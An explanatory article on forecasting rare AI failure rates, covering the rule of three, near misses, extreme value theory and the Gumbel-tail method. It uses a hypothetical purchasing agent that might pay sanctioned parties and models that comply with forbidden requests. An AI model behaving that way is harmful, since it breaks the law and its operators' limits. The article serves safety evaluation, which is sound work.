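# Extrapolating rare AI failure rates from near misses and tail models

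## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted

Extrapolating a rare failure rate means estimating how often an AI system will do something it never did in testing. Such estimates are needed because a system handles far more tasks in use (its deployment set) than in testing before release (its evaluation set). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed language models at billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can happen every day in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about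 a hundred.

Suppose a company gives its purchasing to an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software. The agent reads requests, picks suppliers and sends payments. It must never pay a sanctioned party, meaning a person or firm the law forbids the company to deal with. Before release, the company runs the agent on 10,000 tasks, and it never pays a sanctioned party. After release, it will handle a million tasks a day.

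### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the chance that the agent pays a sanctioned party on any one task, and suppose that the tasks are independent. The chance of m tasks in a row without such a payment is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^m = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/m. This limit on the failure rate after m independent trials without a failure is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it for medicine in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations to use it for series of more than 30 patients.

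For the purchasing agent, 10,000 clean tasks leave room for a rate of 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day that is 300 unlawful payments a day. The true number may well be zero, but the test gives the company no way of choosing between zero and 300. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean tasks, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. (The same arithmetic fixes the mileage that a self-driving car must cover before anyone can call it safe.)

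Measuring a failure rate takes more tasks than putting an upper limit on it, because a measurement requires actual failures. The relative error of a count of k failures is roughly 1 divided by the square root of k, so ten failures fix the rate to within about a third. If one task in a million fails, observing ten failures takes about ten million tasks. In the experiments in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand sampled runs per model typically contained no failure, which limits the rate to at most 0.15% by the rule of three. With only upper limits for the original model and for a copy with further training, it was impossible to tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

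Counting works well enough where failures are common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful response, are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of certifying a model wrongly. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that test, but it provides little evidence about lower rates. A clean result on all 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts as from one that fails once in 2,000, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by a factor of two.

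One objection to the rule of three is that it ignores what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the Bayesian version of this objection: a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation or a decision, and it is "better to be candid than conservative" about prior information. The company may know, for instance, that only one task in 50,000 involves a sanctioned party. Then the failure rate cannot exceed one in 50,000, or 20 payments a day, whatever the rule of three allows. But the same fact weakens the test, because the expected number of tasks with a sanctioned party among 10,000 is only 0.2, so the agent most likely never had the chance to fail.

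### The argument from life-critical software

Engineers of flight-control systems had run into this problem by the early 1990s. The requirement they quoted most often for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was about 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

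*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer with no prior information has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer needs a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Applied to tasks instead of hours, the formula gives the purchasing agent, after its 10,000 clean tasks, about a 1% chance of getting through its first day in use without an unlawful payment. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would improve the figure, but the paper shows that an observer who ends a 1,000-hour test with a median time to failure of a million hours must have more or less believed that figure before the test.

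Butler and Finelli also objected to extrapolation itself. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of a program's failure rate as its programmers removed bugs one by one, and extended the line until it reached the required rate. The line reached that rate after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. More fundamentally, they argued that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at extremely low ones, and that no feasible experiment can settle whether it is. That objection still applies to every method of forecasting rare AI failures.

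Testers can now observe more short of failure than they could with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software, unlike a bridge, gives no warning signs because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part fails from too much of some identifiable stress. A tester can load a beam and watch it bend, but ordinary code has no equivalent. A language model arguably has one, since it assigns a probability to each possible output, and that probability can rise long before anyone sees the output. Whether it rises smoothly enough to extrapolate is an empirical question.

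### Substitutes for a failure count

A near miss is an event that could have become the failure in question but was stopped or happened to end without harm. For example, the purchasing agent drafts a payment to a sanctioned shipping broker, and an automatic check blocks it. Suppose this happens in 40 of the 10,000 test tasks and the check is known to miss one sanctioned payee in 1,000. Multiplying 0.004 by 0.001 gives an estimated failure rate of four in a million, or four unlawful payments a day at a million tasks a day, even though no unlawful payment went through in the test.

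Near misses are themselves uncommon, so most tasks add nothing to the count. A risk score measures how close a task came to a failure, and every task can be given one. A reviewer might give 5 out of 100 to an order of paper from a known local shop, and 70 to a task in which the agent shortlisted a firm with a sanctioned owner and then dropped it because of its price. The 10,000 tasks now yield 10,000 scores. The highest scores describe the tail, the part of the distribution that holds its rarest and most extreme values, and extreme value theory supplies formulas for extending a tail beyond the data. The score need not come from a reviewer. For a simulated agent that crosses a grid with hidden traps, Schwarzer and Niekum use expected regret, the amount by which the agent can be expected to fall short of the best possible result.

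A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when given that query once. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same purchase request can end differently on different runs. If the company runs one request 10,000 times and the agent pays a sanctioned party in four of the runs, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.0004. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model usually refuses.

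Estimating each query's failure probability by running the query repeatedly brings back the counting problem. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this by computing the probability of one specific harmful text in a single pass through the model. However, the probability of one exact wording may differ a good deal from the probability of useful harmful instructions in any wording. A comparable shortcut is harder to find for an agent whose payment comes after dozens of steps.

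### What a forecast may be a forecast of

The rule of three bounds the failure rate per task, which is the fraction of all tasks that end in a failure. A regulator might care more about the chance that the company breaks the law at all, meaning the chance of at least one failure in n tasks. With a constant rate p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one unlawful payment on the first day. At one in a hundred million, the daily chance is only 1%, but over a year it is 97%. When the probability differs from query to query, the formula becomes 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk.

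A forecast can also target the worst case among n tasks, meaning the highest risk score that will occur. For elicitation probabilities, this is the worst-query risk, the highest value among n deployment queries. Two agents can have the same failure rate but very different worst-query risks. Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a sanctioned party on each task, while another always pays the sanctioned party on one task in a million and never on the rest. Both have the same failure rate per task and the same chance of at least one failure in a million different tasks. The first agent's worst-query risk is one in a million. The second's is 100% once the bad task turns up, and a supplier who stumbles on that task can repeat it at will.

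### What every method takes for granted

All these methods assume that deployment tasks resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state as a premise that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Strigini attached the same condition to software testing, and added that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. If the company tests its agent on buying office supplies and then lets it buy sea freight, 3/m limits only the failure rate for office supplies.

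Honest random sampling does not fully solve this. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a kind of task can be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the sample behind the forecast, so its failures don't affect the scores. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a related quantity, the chance that the next task will reveal a failure mode that testing has not yet shown. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. But it still relies on counting. If testing has produced no failures, then every failure is of an unseen kind, and no valid 95% bound can fall much below 3/m.

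The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand test tasks generated from 50 templates may provide little more evidence than 50 tasks would. Failures in deployment can also share a cause, as when one outdated copy of the sanctions list lets through hundreds of payments in a morning. Independence matters even more when a forecast multiplies probabilities, as the near-miss estimate of four in a million did. That calculation holds only if the check's errors are independent of the agent's, which they aren't if both tend to misread the same transliterated names.

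Butler and Finelli discuss the same mistake in systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal the difference. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

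Finally, the near event and the failure must share a cause. Suppose all 40 blocked payments were addressed to firms named on the sanctions list, while the payments that get through go to shell companies that are on no list. The check never reacts to a shell company, so these failures can become more common without producing any near misses. Teaching the agent to read the list would then remove the near misses without reducing the failures.

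### When an extrapolation has held up

The way to judge a forecast is to back-test it, which means comparing it with what was later observed. Since the quantities are small and span many powers of ten, researchers usually measure the error as a ratio. Jones and colleagues report how often their forecast is within a factor of ten of the observed value. This standard is generous, because a forecast of four unlawful payments a day would pass if the true number were 0.4 or 40, and a company might well act differently in the two cases.

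The direction of a forecast's error matters as well as its size, because an underestimate gives the developer false security. Jones and colleagues therefore also count the share of forecasts that came out too low. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares its forecasts with two simpler estimates, the failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts and the rate already seen in production. A forecast within a factor of two of the true rate adds little if last month's production rate was at least as close.

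Chance also makes it hard to compare a forecast with the observed failures. If a system fails on average once per million tasks, a day of a million tasks has a 37% chance of no failures and an 8% chance of three or more, so one day's count can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. A deployment set that researchers hold back from the same pool of queries can test whether the tail continues as predicted, but not whether users ask for different things after release. A back-test also covers only the scale of its deployment set, so a correct forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 does not show that the method works at a billion.

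## How extreme value theory extends a tail beyond the data

Forecasting failures that no test has produced requires a reason to expect the tail to continue in a regular way. Extreme value theory provides one through two limit theorems, which do for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under mild conditions, the average of many independent observations has a nearly normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual observations, and the highest of them also has a distribution of a predictable kind.

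### The two limit theorems

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent gives every task a risk score, splits the tasks into batches of m, and writes down the highest score in each batch. Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 showed that, if the distribution of these maxima settles down at all as the batches grow, it settles into one of three types. A Gumbel distribution comes from tails that fall off roughly exponentially, a Fréchet distribution from heavier tails that fall off as a power of the score, and a Weibull distribution from tails that stop at some highest possible value. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, write all three as one formula:

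P{(Mₘ − bₘ)/aₘ ≤ y} → exp{−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)} as m → ∞

Here Mₘ is the highest of m independent scores, and bₘ and aₘ shift and rescale it to account for the batch size. The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines the type of distribution, which is Fréchet if ξ is positive, Weibull if it is negative, and Gumbel if it is zero. In the Gumbel case, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−y)).

Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved the companion theorem in the 1970s. It concerns excesses, meaning the amounts by which scores pass a high threshold u. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution. For a score X and a high enough u,

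P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and when ξ is zero the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ is the same number as in the theorem on maxima.

The formula for excesses follows from the one for maxima. The highest score in a batch is at most x only if all m scores are, which has probability F(x)^m, where F(x) is the chance that a single score is at most x. Far out in the tail, this is close to exp{−m(1 − F(x))}. Matching it to the limit for maxima shows that the chance of a single score above x must be proportional to (1 + ξ(x − b)/a)^(−1/ξ), where a and b stand for aₘ and bₘ. Dividing this expression at u + y by its value at u gives the generalized Pareto formula, with σ = a + ξ(u − b). The threshold u affects σ but not ξ, so a curve fitted at one threshold can also describe the tail further up.

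The shape parameter ξ determines how the chance of going at least one unit higher changes with the level a task has already reached. With σ = 1 and ξ = 0, 37% of the tasks that reach any level above the threshold go at least one unit beyond it. If ξ is instead 0.2, that share grows from 40% at the threshold to 67% seven units above it. If ξ is −0.1, the share shrinks from 35% to under 2% over the same range, and no score can be more than σ/|ξ| = 10 units above the threshold.

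### From scores to a failure rate

The practical procedure is called peaks over threshold, and *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) describes the usual version. Analysts first choose a threshold, which must be high enough that the excesses are close to the limiting form but low enough to leave enough of them to fit. They try a range of thresholds and look for a region in which the estimate of ξ stays level and the average excess follows a straight line as the threshold rises, since an exact generalized Pareto tail has both properties. High values often arrive in clusters, as when one dubious supplier sends ten invoices in a day, so analysts commonly keep only the highest value from each cluster.

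Trying several thresholds also makes it possible to pick the one that gives the most favourable result. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. At one of five thresholds, the 97th percentile, two models appeared to differ in ξ by 0.14, but the estimate for one of them shifted too much at neighbouring thresholds for the difference to count.

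The analyst then fits the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. To check the fit, the analyst plots the observed excesses against those the fitted curve predicts, or runs a goodness-of-fit test. A fit can pass the test and still give an unreliable estimate of ξ. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 excesses, Zhou found that adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fit passed the test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

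Last, the analyst reads off the probability of reaching the violation point x, the score at which the failure occurs. If N of the n tasks exceed the threshold, then

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The uncertainty around this figure is usually much larger on one side than on the other. Belzile and Davison warn that the familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, can be "appallingly bad" here, and recommend intervals derived from the likelihood instead.

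### One test with three possible tails

Suppose reviewers score 2,000 of the purchasing agent's test tasks, and 100 of them, or 5%, score above the threshold of 4. The fitted scale is 1, and a payment to a sanctioned party corresponds to a score of 12, which is 8 units above the threshold. No test task scored that high. If ξ is 0, the estimated rate is 0.05 × e^(−8), or about 1.7 in 100,000. If ξ is 0.2, it is 0.05 × 2.6^(−5), or 4.2 in 10,000. If ξ is −0.1, it is 0.05 × 0.2^10, or 5 in a billion.

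| Shape parameter ξ | Expected excesses of more than 2 units, out of 100 | Estimated violation rate | Expected violations in a million tasks | Median highest score in a million tasks (units above threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11 | 5 in a billion | 0.005 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 14 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 17 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 421 | 42 |

The three tails are similar where the company has data. They predict 11, 14 and 19 excesses of more than two units, and such counts vary by three or four through chance alone. Zhou gives the standard error of ξ as approximately (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, which is 0.1 for 100 excesses when ξ is near zero. If the company estimated ξ at 0.05, all three values of ξ would lie within two standard errors of the estimate, and their forecasts range from about one unlawful payment in 200 days to more than 400 a day.

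The absence of violations in the test is only weak evidence against a ξ of 0.2. With that value, the 2,000 tasks would contain 0.84 violations on average, so there would still be a 43% chance of seeing none.

More scores narrow the range slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many excesses. If reviewers scored all 10,000 test tasks, the company would have about 500 excesses and a standard error of about 0.045. If the estimate of ξ were exactly zero, two standard errors on either side, with the scale held at 1, would still give rates from 4 in 100 million to 1.2 in 10,000. The upper end is only 2.5 times lower than the limit of 3 in 10,000 that the rule of three gives without any scores. The scores also give a central estimate and let reviewers see which tasks came closest to failing.

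Comparing two systems takes more data. Zhou calculates that a tester needs at least 1,570 excesses from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ. At a 95th-percentile threshold, that takes about 31,400 prompts per system.

### What a risk score must satisfy

The calculation also requires that higher scores be closer to violation and that the violation sit at a definite point on the scale. Some fields have a natural measure of closeness. Road-safety researchers can use time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would hit each other, which is zero at a crash. A reviewer's impression of risk isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. If reviewers give high scores to payments that are large or urgent, the fitted tail describes large and urgent payments, and extending it gives little information about payments to sanctioned parties. The company could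 partly test the ordering by rerunning tasks from several score bands and checking whether blocked payments become more common as the score rises.

The scale must also not saturate near the violation point. Probabilities are prone to this because they cannot exceed 1. Zhou's toxicity scores came from Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a probability. When the tail was fitted to scores above the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ for the four models lay between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a heavy tail with no upper limit, even though the score cannot exceed 1. Above the 99th percentile, the estimate for one model, Mistral-Nemo, dropped to −1.01 because many of its scores were just below 1. A murder threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's rant and a quoted quarrel all scored between 0.995 and 0.998.

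The usual remedy is to stretch the scale before fitting. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, which spreads out values crowded near the cap. It also separates very small probabilities, such as one in a million and one in a billion, which both look like zero on the raw scale. After this transformation, Zhou's fits above the 99th percentile passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models, and the estimates of ξ fell between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tails had come from the raw scale. But a transformation can't recover a distinction that the classifier never made, so it would not help a company whose reviewers gave 100 out of 100 to everything that alarmed them.

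Stretching the score scale nonlinearly can change ξ without changing how the tasks rank. If a score X has an exponential tail with a scale parameter of 1, its ξ is 0, while e^(0.2X) ranks every task in the same order but has a ξ of 0.2. The shape parameter depends on both the agent and the score scale. With perfect knowledge of the tail, both scales would give the same failure rate, but fits to the same 100 tasks, one on each scale, can disagree widely beyond the data.

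A jump in the scale is harder to fix than a cap. Suppose the agent either drops a sanctioned supplier early, which reviewers score at 6, or goes on to pay it, with nothing in between. The scores up to 6 then contain no information on how often the agent pays.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models catastrophes that occur when a system crosses a threshold. A control parameter α, which might represent the computing resources behind the system or the intensity of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. While α is below a critical value α_c, the system rests in a safe equilibrium with zero loss. When α rises above α_c, that equilibrium disappears and the system jumps to a distant state with a large loss. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then effectively the chance that α crosses α_c, and that under suitable assumptions the losses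 have a generalized Pareto tail with a positive ξ. Where developers can identify such a parameter, keeping it well below α_c would limit the risk of catastrophe.

This is a toy model without data, and Perrier leaves open what α would be in a real system. The mathematics also has a gap. The theorem assumes that a loss above y occurs when α exceeds α_c by at least some margin, and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. But a shrinking margin becomes more likely to be exceeded, while the chance of a loss above y cannot rise as y grows. In Perrier's worked formula, the margin grows with y instead. Whether losses have a heavy tail then depends on the distribution of α, which the model assumes. Regardless of the theorem, all losses below α_c are zero in this model, so a forecaster who recorded only losses in that range would have nothing to extrapolate and would need to measure α.

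The last condition is that the same process produces both the moderate and the extreme scores. Zhou also scored each text by how improbable it was under one language model. This score has no cap, yet the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold reported. The highest-scoring texts were fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting, which have little in common with the ordinary prose that scored lower. The purchasing agent could have a similar problem if its moderate scores came from misread supplier names and its violations from deliberate fraud.

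### The case for extrapolating, and its limits

The main argument for extreme value theory is that an analyst can know very little about how a system fails and still know what family of curves its tail belongs to. The generalized Pareto form comes from a theorem that covers most familiar distributions. Butler and Finelli had no such theorem behind their straight line through a program's falling failure rate, which they chose because it fitted at moderate rates. The generalized Pareto form also has a long record of use in hydrology, where engineers must design for floods larger than any yet measured, and in insurance, where a few claims can outweigh all the rest. Süveges and Davison counted around 450 articles in 2008 alone that mentioned the method or the distribution in the title or abstract.

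However, the theorems describe the limit as the threshold rises indefinitely, and real thresholds are finite. Belzile and Davison explain that the shape that best fits the data at a finite threshold generally differs from the limiting one, so extrapolation far beyond the data will "inevitably be biased". The normal distribution, for example, approaches its limit slowly. Its limiting ξ is 0, but their formula gives a best local value of about −0.2 at the 95th percentile, and still about −0.05 at the level that one observation in 100,000 exceeds. A generalized Pareto curve matched to the normal distribution at the 95th percentile ends about 4.04 standard deviations above the mean, so it gives a zero chance of anything higher. The true chance is about 2.7 in 100,000. If values above that point were violations, a million tasks a day would produce about 27 violations a day after a forecast of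 none.

Small samples bias forecasts in the same direction. In simulations with 20 to 50 excesses, Belzile and Davison found that maximum likelihood tends to underestimate ξ even when the generalized Pareto model is exactly right. It also tends to overestimate σ, which partly offsets the error, but forecasts far into the tail still tend to understate how large the extremes will be.

Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation also still applies, because two curves that fit the data equally well up to the highest observed score may diverge immediately above it.

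### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

On 15 December 1999, the airport at Maiquetía on the coast of Venezuela recorded 410.4 mm of rain in a day, almost three times its previous record. Floods and landslides that month killed an estimated 30,000 people. Hydrologists had fitted a Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero, to the airport's annual maxima, which went back to 1951. Süveges and Davison report that no diagnostic had indicated a bad fit. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) calculate in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* that, under this model, such a day should come once in 17.6 million years.

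Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalysed the earlier records and concluded that the event had been much more plausible than that. The later paper by Sisson and colleagues uses only data from before the storm to show how much each change to the method contributed. Estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero cut the return period, the average wait between such events, to 4,280 years. Averaging over all plausible parameter values, instead of using only the best-fitting ones, cut it to 660 years. Using daily records and letting the wet and dry seasons have different tails cut it to about 130 years, or roughly a one-in-three chance within any 50 years.

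Averaging over ξ raises the estimate so much because heavy tails contribute most of the average. In the purchasing example, equal weights on the three values of ξ give a violation rate of about 1.5 in 10,000, nearly nine times the estimate for a ξ of zero. Fixing ξ at zero excludes the possibility of a heavy tail. The Gumbel-tail method for elicitation probabilities also fixes ξ at zero, after transforming the probabilities.

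Estimating ξ was not enough on its own, though. Süveges and Davison fitted generalized Pareto tails to December to April rainfall, again leaving out December 1999, at two thresholds that looked equally acceptable in their diagnostics. At the 97th percentile, ξ was 0.27 and the return period was about 600 years. At the 99th percentile, ξ was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. The standard error of ξ was 0.14 both times. Statisticians normally consider a higher threshold safer because the tail above it should be closer to the limit, but here it gave the worse answer.

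Their tentative explanation is a mixture of weather systems. A common type of rain with a light tail may dominate around the 99th percentile, while a rarer type with a heavy tail usually produces smaller amounts but occasionally an enormous one. In a follow-up, *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012), they also blamed poor treatment of clusters, since the rain of 15 December was part of a run of three consecutive days of extreme rain.

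Similar problems have appeared outside Venezuela. Sisson and colleagues estimated how often Lake Managua in Nicaragua would reach the level that Hurricane Mitch caused in 1998. A Gumbel model gave a return period of more than 800,000 years, while a model with ξ estimated from the data gave 916 years. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) notes that hydrologists had adopted the Gumbel distribution because daily rainfall showed no power-law tail, and cites several reports that it underestimates extreme rain. Coles and Pericchi warned that naive use of the method could create a "false sense of security".

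Hindsight weakens the evidence for the better models. Statisticians proposed them after the storm, when they knew how much had fallen and could look for an analysis that made it plausible. Their work shows that the standard forecast was badly wrong, but not that anyone in 1998 would have chosen the 130-year model over its rivals.

Leaning towards heavy tails has a drawback too, because the estimates can be too high to act on. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues put the daily rainfall to expect once in 100 years at 232 mm with a Gumbel model and at 416 mm when they estimated ξ and averaged over the uncertainty. Hydrologists objected that the most extreme estimates of this kind were physically unrealistic, and Sisson and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to afford to build for them. A company that planned for 421 unlawful payments a day would probably never release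 its purchasing agent, even if the true number were zero.

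## Forecasting from the probability that each query causes a failure

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting rare failures of language models. This Gumbel-tail method is based on the Gumbel distribution, which understated the danger of extreme rain in Venezuela. The method uses each query's elicitation probability as a risk score, rescales the scores so that their tail becomes roughly a straight line, and extends the line to the number of queries in the deployment set.

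### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster first estimates the elicitation probability p of each of the m queries in the evaluation set and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so it avoids the crowding near 1 that spoiled Zhou's raw toxicity scores. A p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.001 gives −1.93, and 0.99 gives 4.60.

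The next step is to estimate how rare each score is. Let S be the share of queries that score higher than a given value. The i-th highest of m scores gets S = i/(m + 1), a convention that Jones and colleagues do not state but that Schwarzer and Niekum inferred from their plotted points. With 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores therefore run from a rarity of about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. A least-squares fit to these ten points alone gives the line

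log S = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast of the highest score among n deployment queries. At that score S equals 1/n, so the line gives −log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this formula with −b in place of +b, although the line above it is correct. Undoing the transformation turns the score back into a probability, q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Substituting for Q(n) gives

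−log q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and every tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(1/a).

Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent on 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has a probability above 0.0001 of ending in a payment to a sanctioned party, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The values of −log q are 9.21 and 6.91, so increasing n tenfold reduces −log q by a quarter. (The fitted line has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4.) Reducing it by another quarter gives 5.18 at 10,000 requests, which is a worst-query risk of about 0.006. The forecast is about 0.02 at 100,000 requests and 0.29 at a billion. With the misprinted sign, the forecast at 10,000 requests would be 0.98.

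The forecast rises more slowly than a direct extrapolation of the raw probabilities would. These grew tenfold between the two observed points, and at that pace they would reach 0.1 at 100,000 requests and 10 at ten million, which is impossible for a probability. The transformation keeps every forecast below 1.

A straight line in these coordinates means that the tail of ψ is exponential, with a shape parameter of zero, although the limit theorems also allow bounded and heavy tails. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with training a language model, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for that query might shrink in the same way. The evidence for the method comes from its back-tests, since the analogy only gives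 a reason to try the line.

A slope estimated from ten points is also imprecise. If the tail is exponential, the average excess over the threshold, which determines the slope, is uncertain by about a third (one divided by the square root of ten). In the example, changing 1/a by a third in either direction while keeping the value at 1,000 requests fixed gives forecasts from 0.9% to 4% at 100,000 requests and from 11% to 50% at a billion. Even these ranges assume that the tail stays straight.

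### Back-tests on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, write 100,000 queries that might draw out a particular piece of information. They discarded queries that contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which are the versions before training as assistants.

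In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one short sentence that answered the question. The researchers split each pool of queries into separate pairs, each with an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. Each pool was only large enough for one pair at the largest size, so there was only one check at that size for each combination of substance and model.

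The researchers compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores ψ using their mean and standard deviation, then calculates the expected maximum. The baseline extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most dangerous ones. Error is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and observed values, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

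| Quantity forecast | Source of the elicitation probabilities | Error of the Gumbel-tail method | Error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | Exact sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | Key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | Exact sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
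| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Multiple-choice answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues found that 72% of forecasts overall were within a factor of ten of the observed value, and 86% were when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's error by 0.68 on average, against 0.08 for the log-normal baseline. One would expect this difference if the highest of 100 scores are often not far enough into the tail.

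An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which seems inconsistent with 72% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Such misses can easily happen when probabilities are tiny, because an error of 0.1 in ψ changes −log p by about 10%. This shifts the forecast by a factor of 1.6 for a query with a probability of 0.01, but by a factor of more than 100 at 10⁻²⁰. Since 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²² are both negligible, the large logarithmic errors in this experiment are less alarming than they look. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but this is also less impressive than it looks because most of the true values were close to zero.

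The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecasts in 72%. The log-normal forecasts were biased low because a normal tail falls off faster than an exponential one, and the observed tails were closer to exponential. The Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate, and its overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this to the rank convention, which on average treats the highest evaluation scores as less rare than they are. However, they later found a set of prompts on which the method under-predicted for every model they tried.

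### Frequent offenders and accumulated risk

The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries that routinely produce the failure, meaning their elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The forecast is 1/n, where n is the number of queries at which the line reaches the threshold. In the purchasing example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 100 billion requests, so the forecast is that about one request in 100 billion will produce the failure more than half the time.

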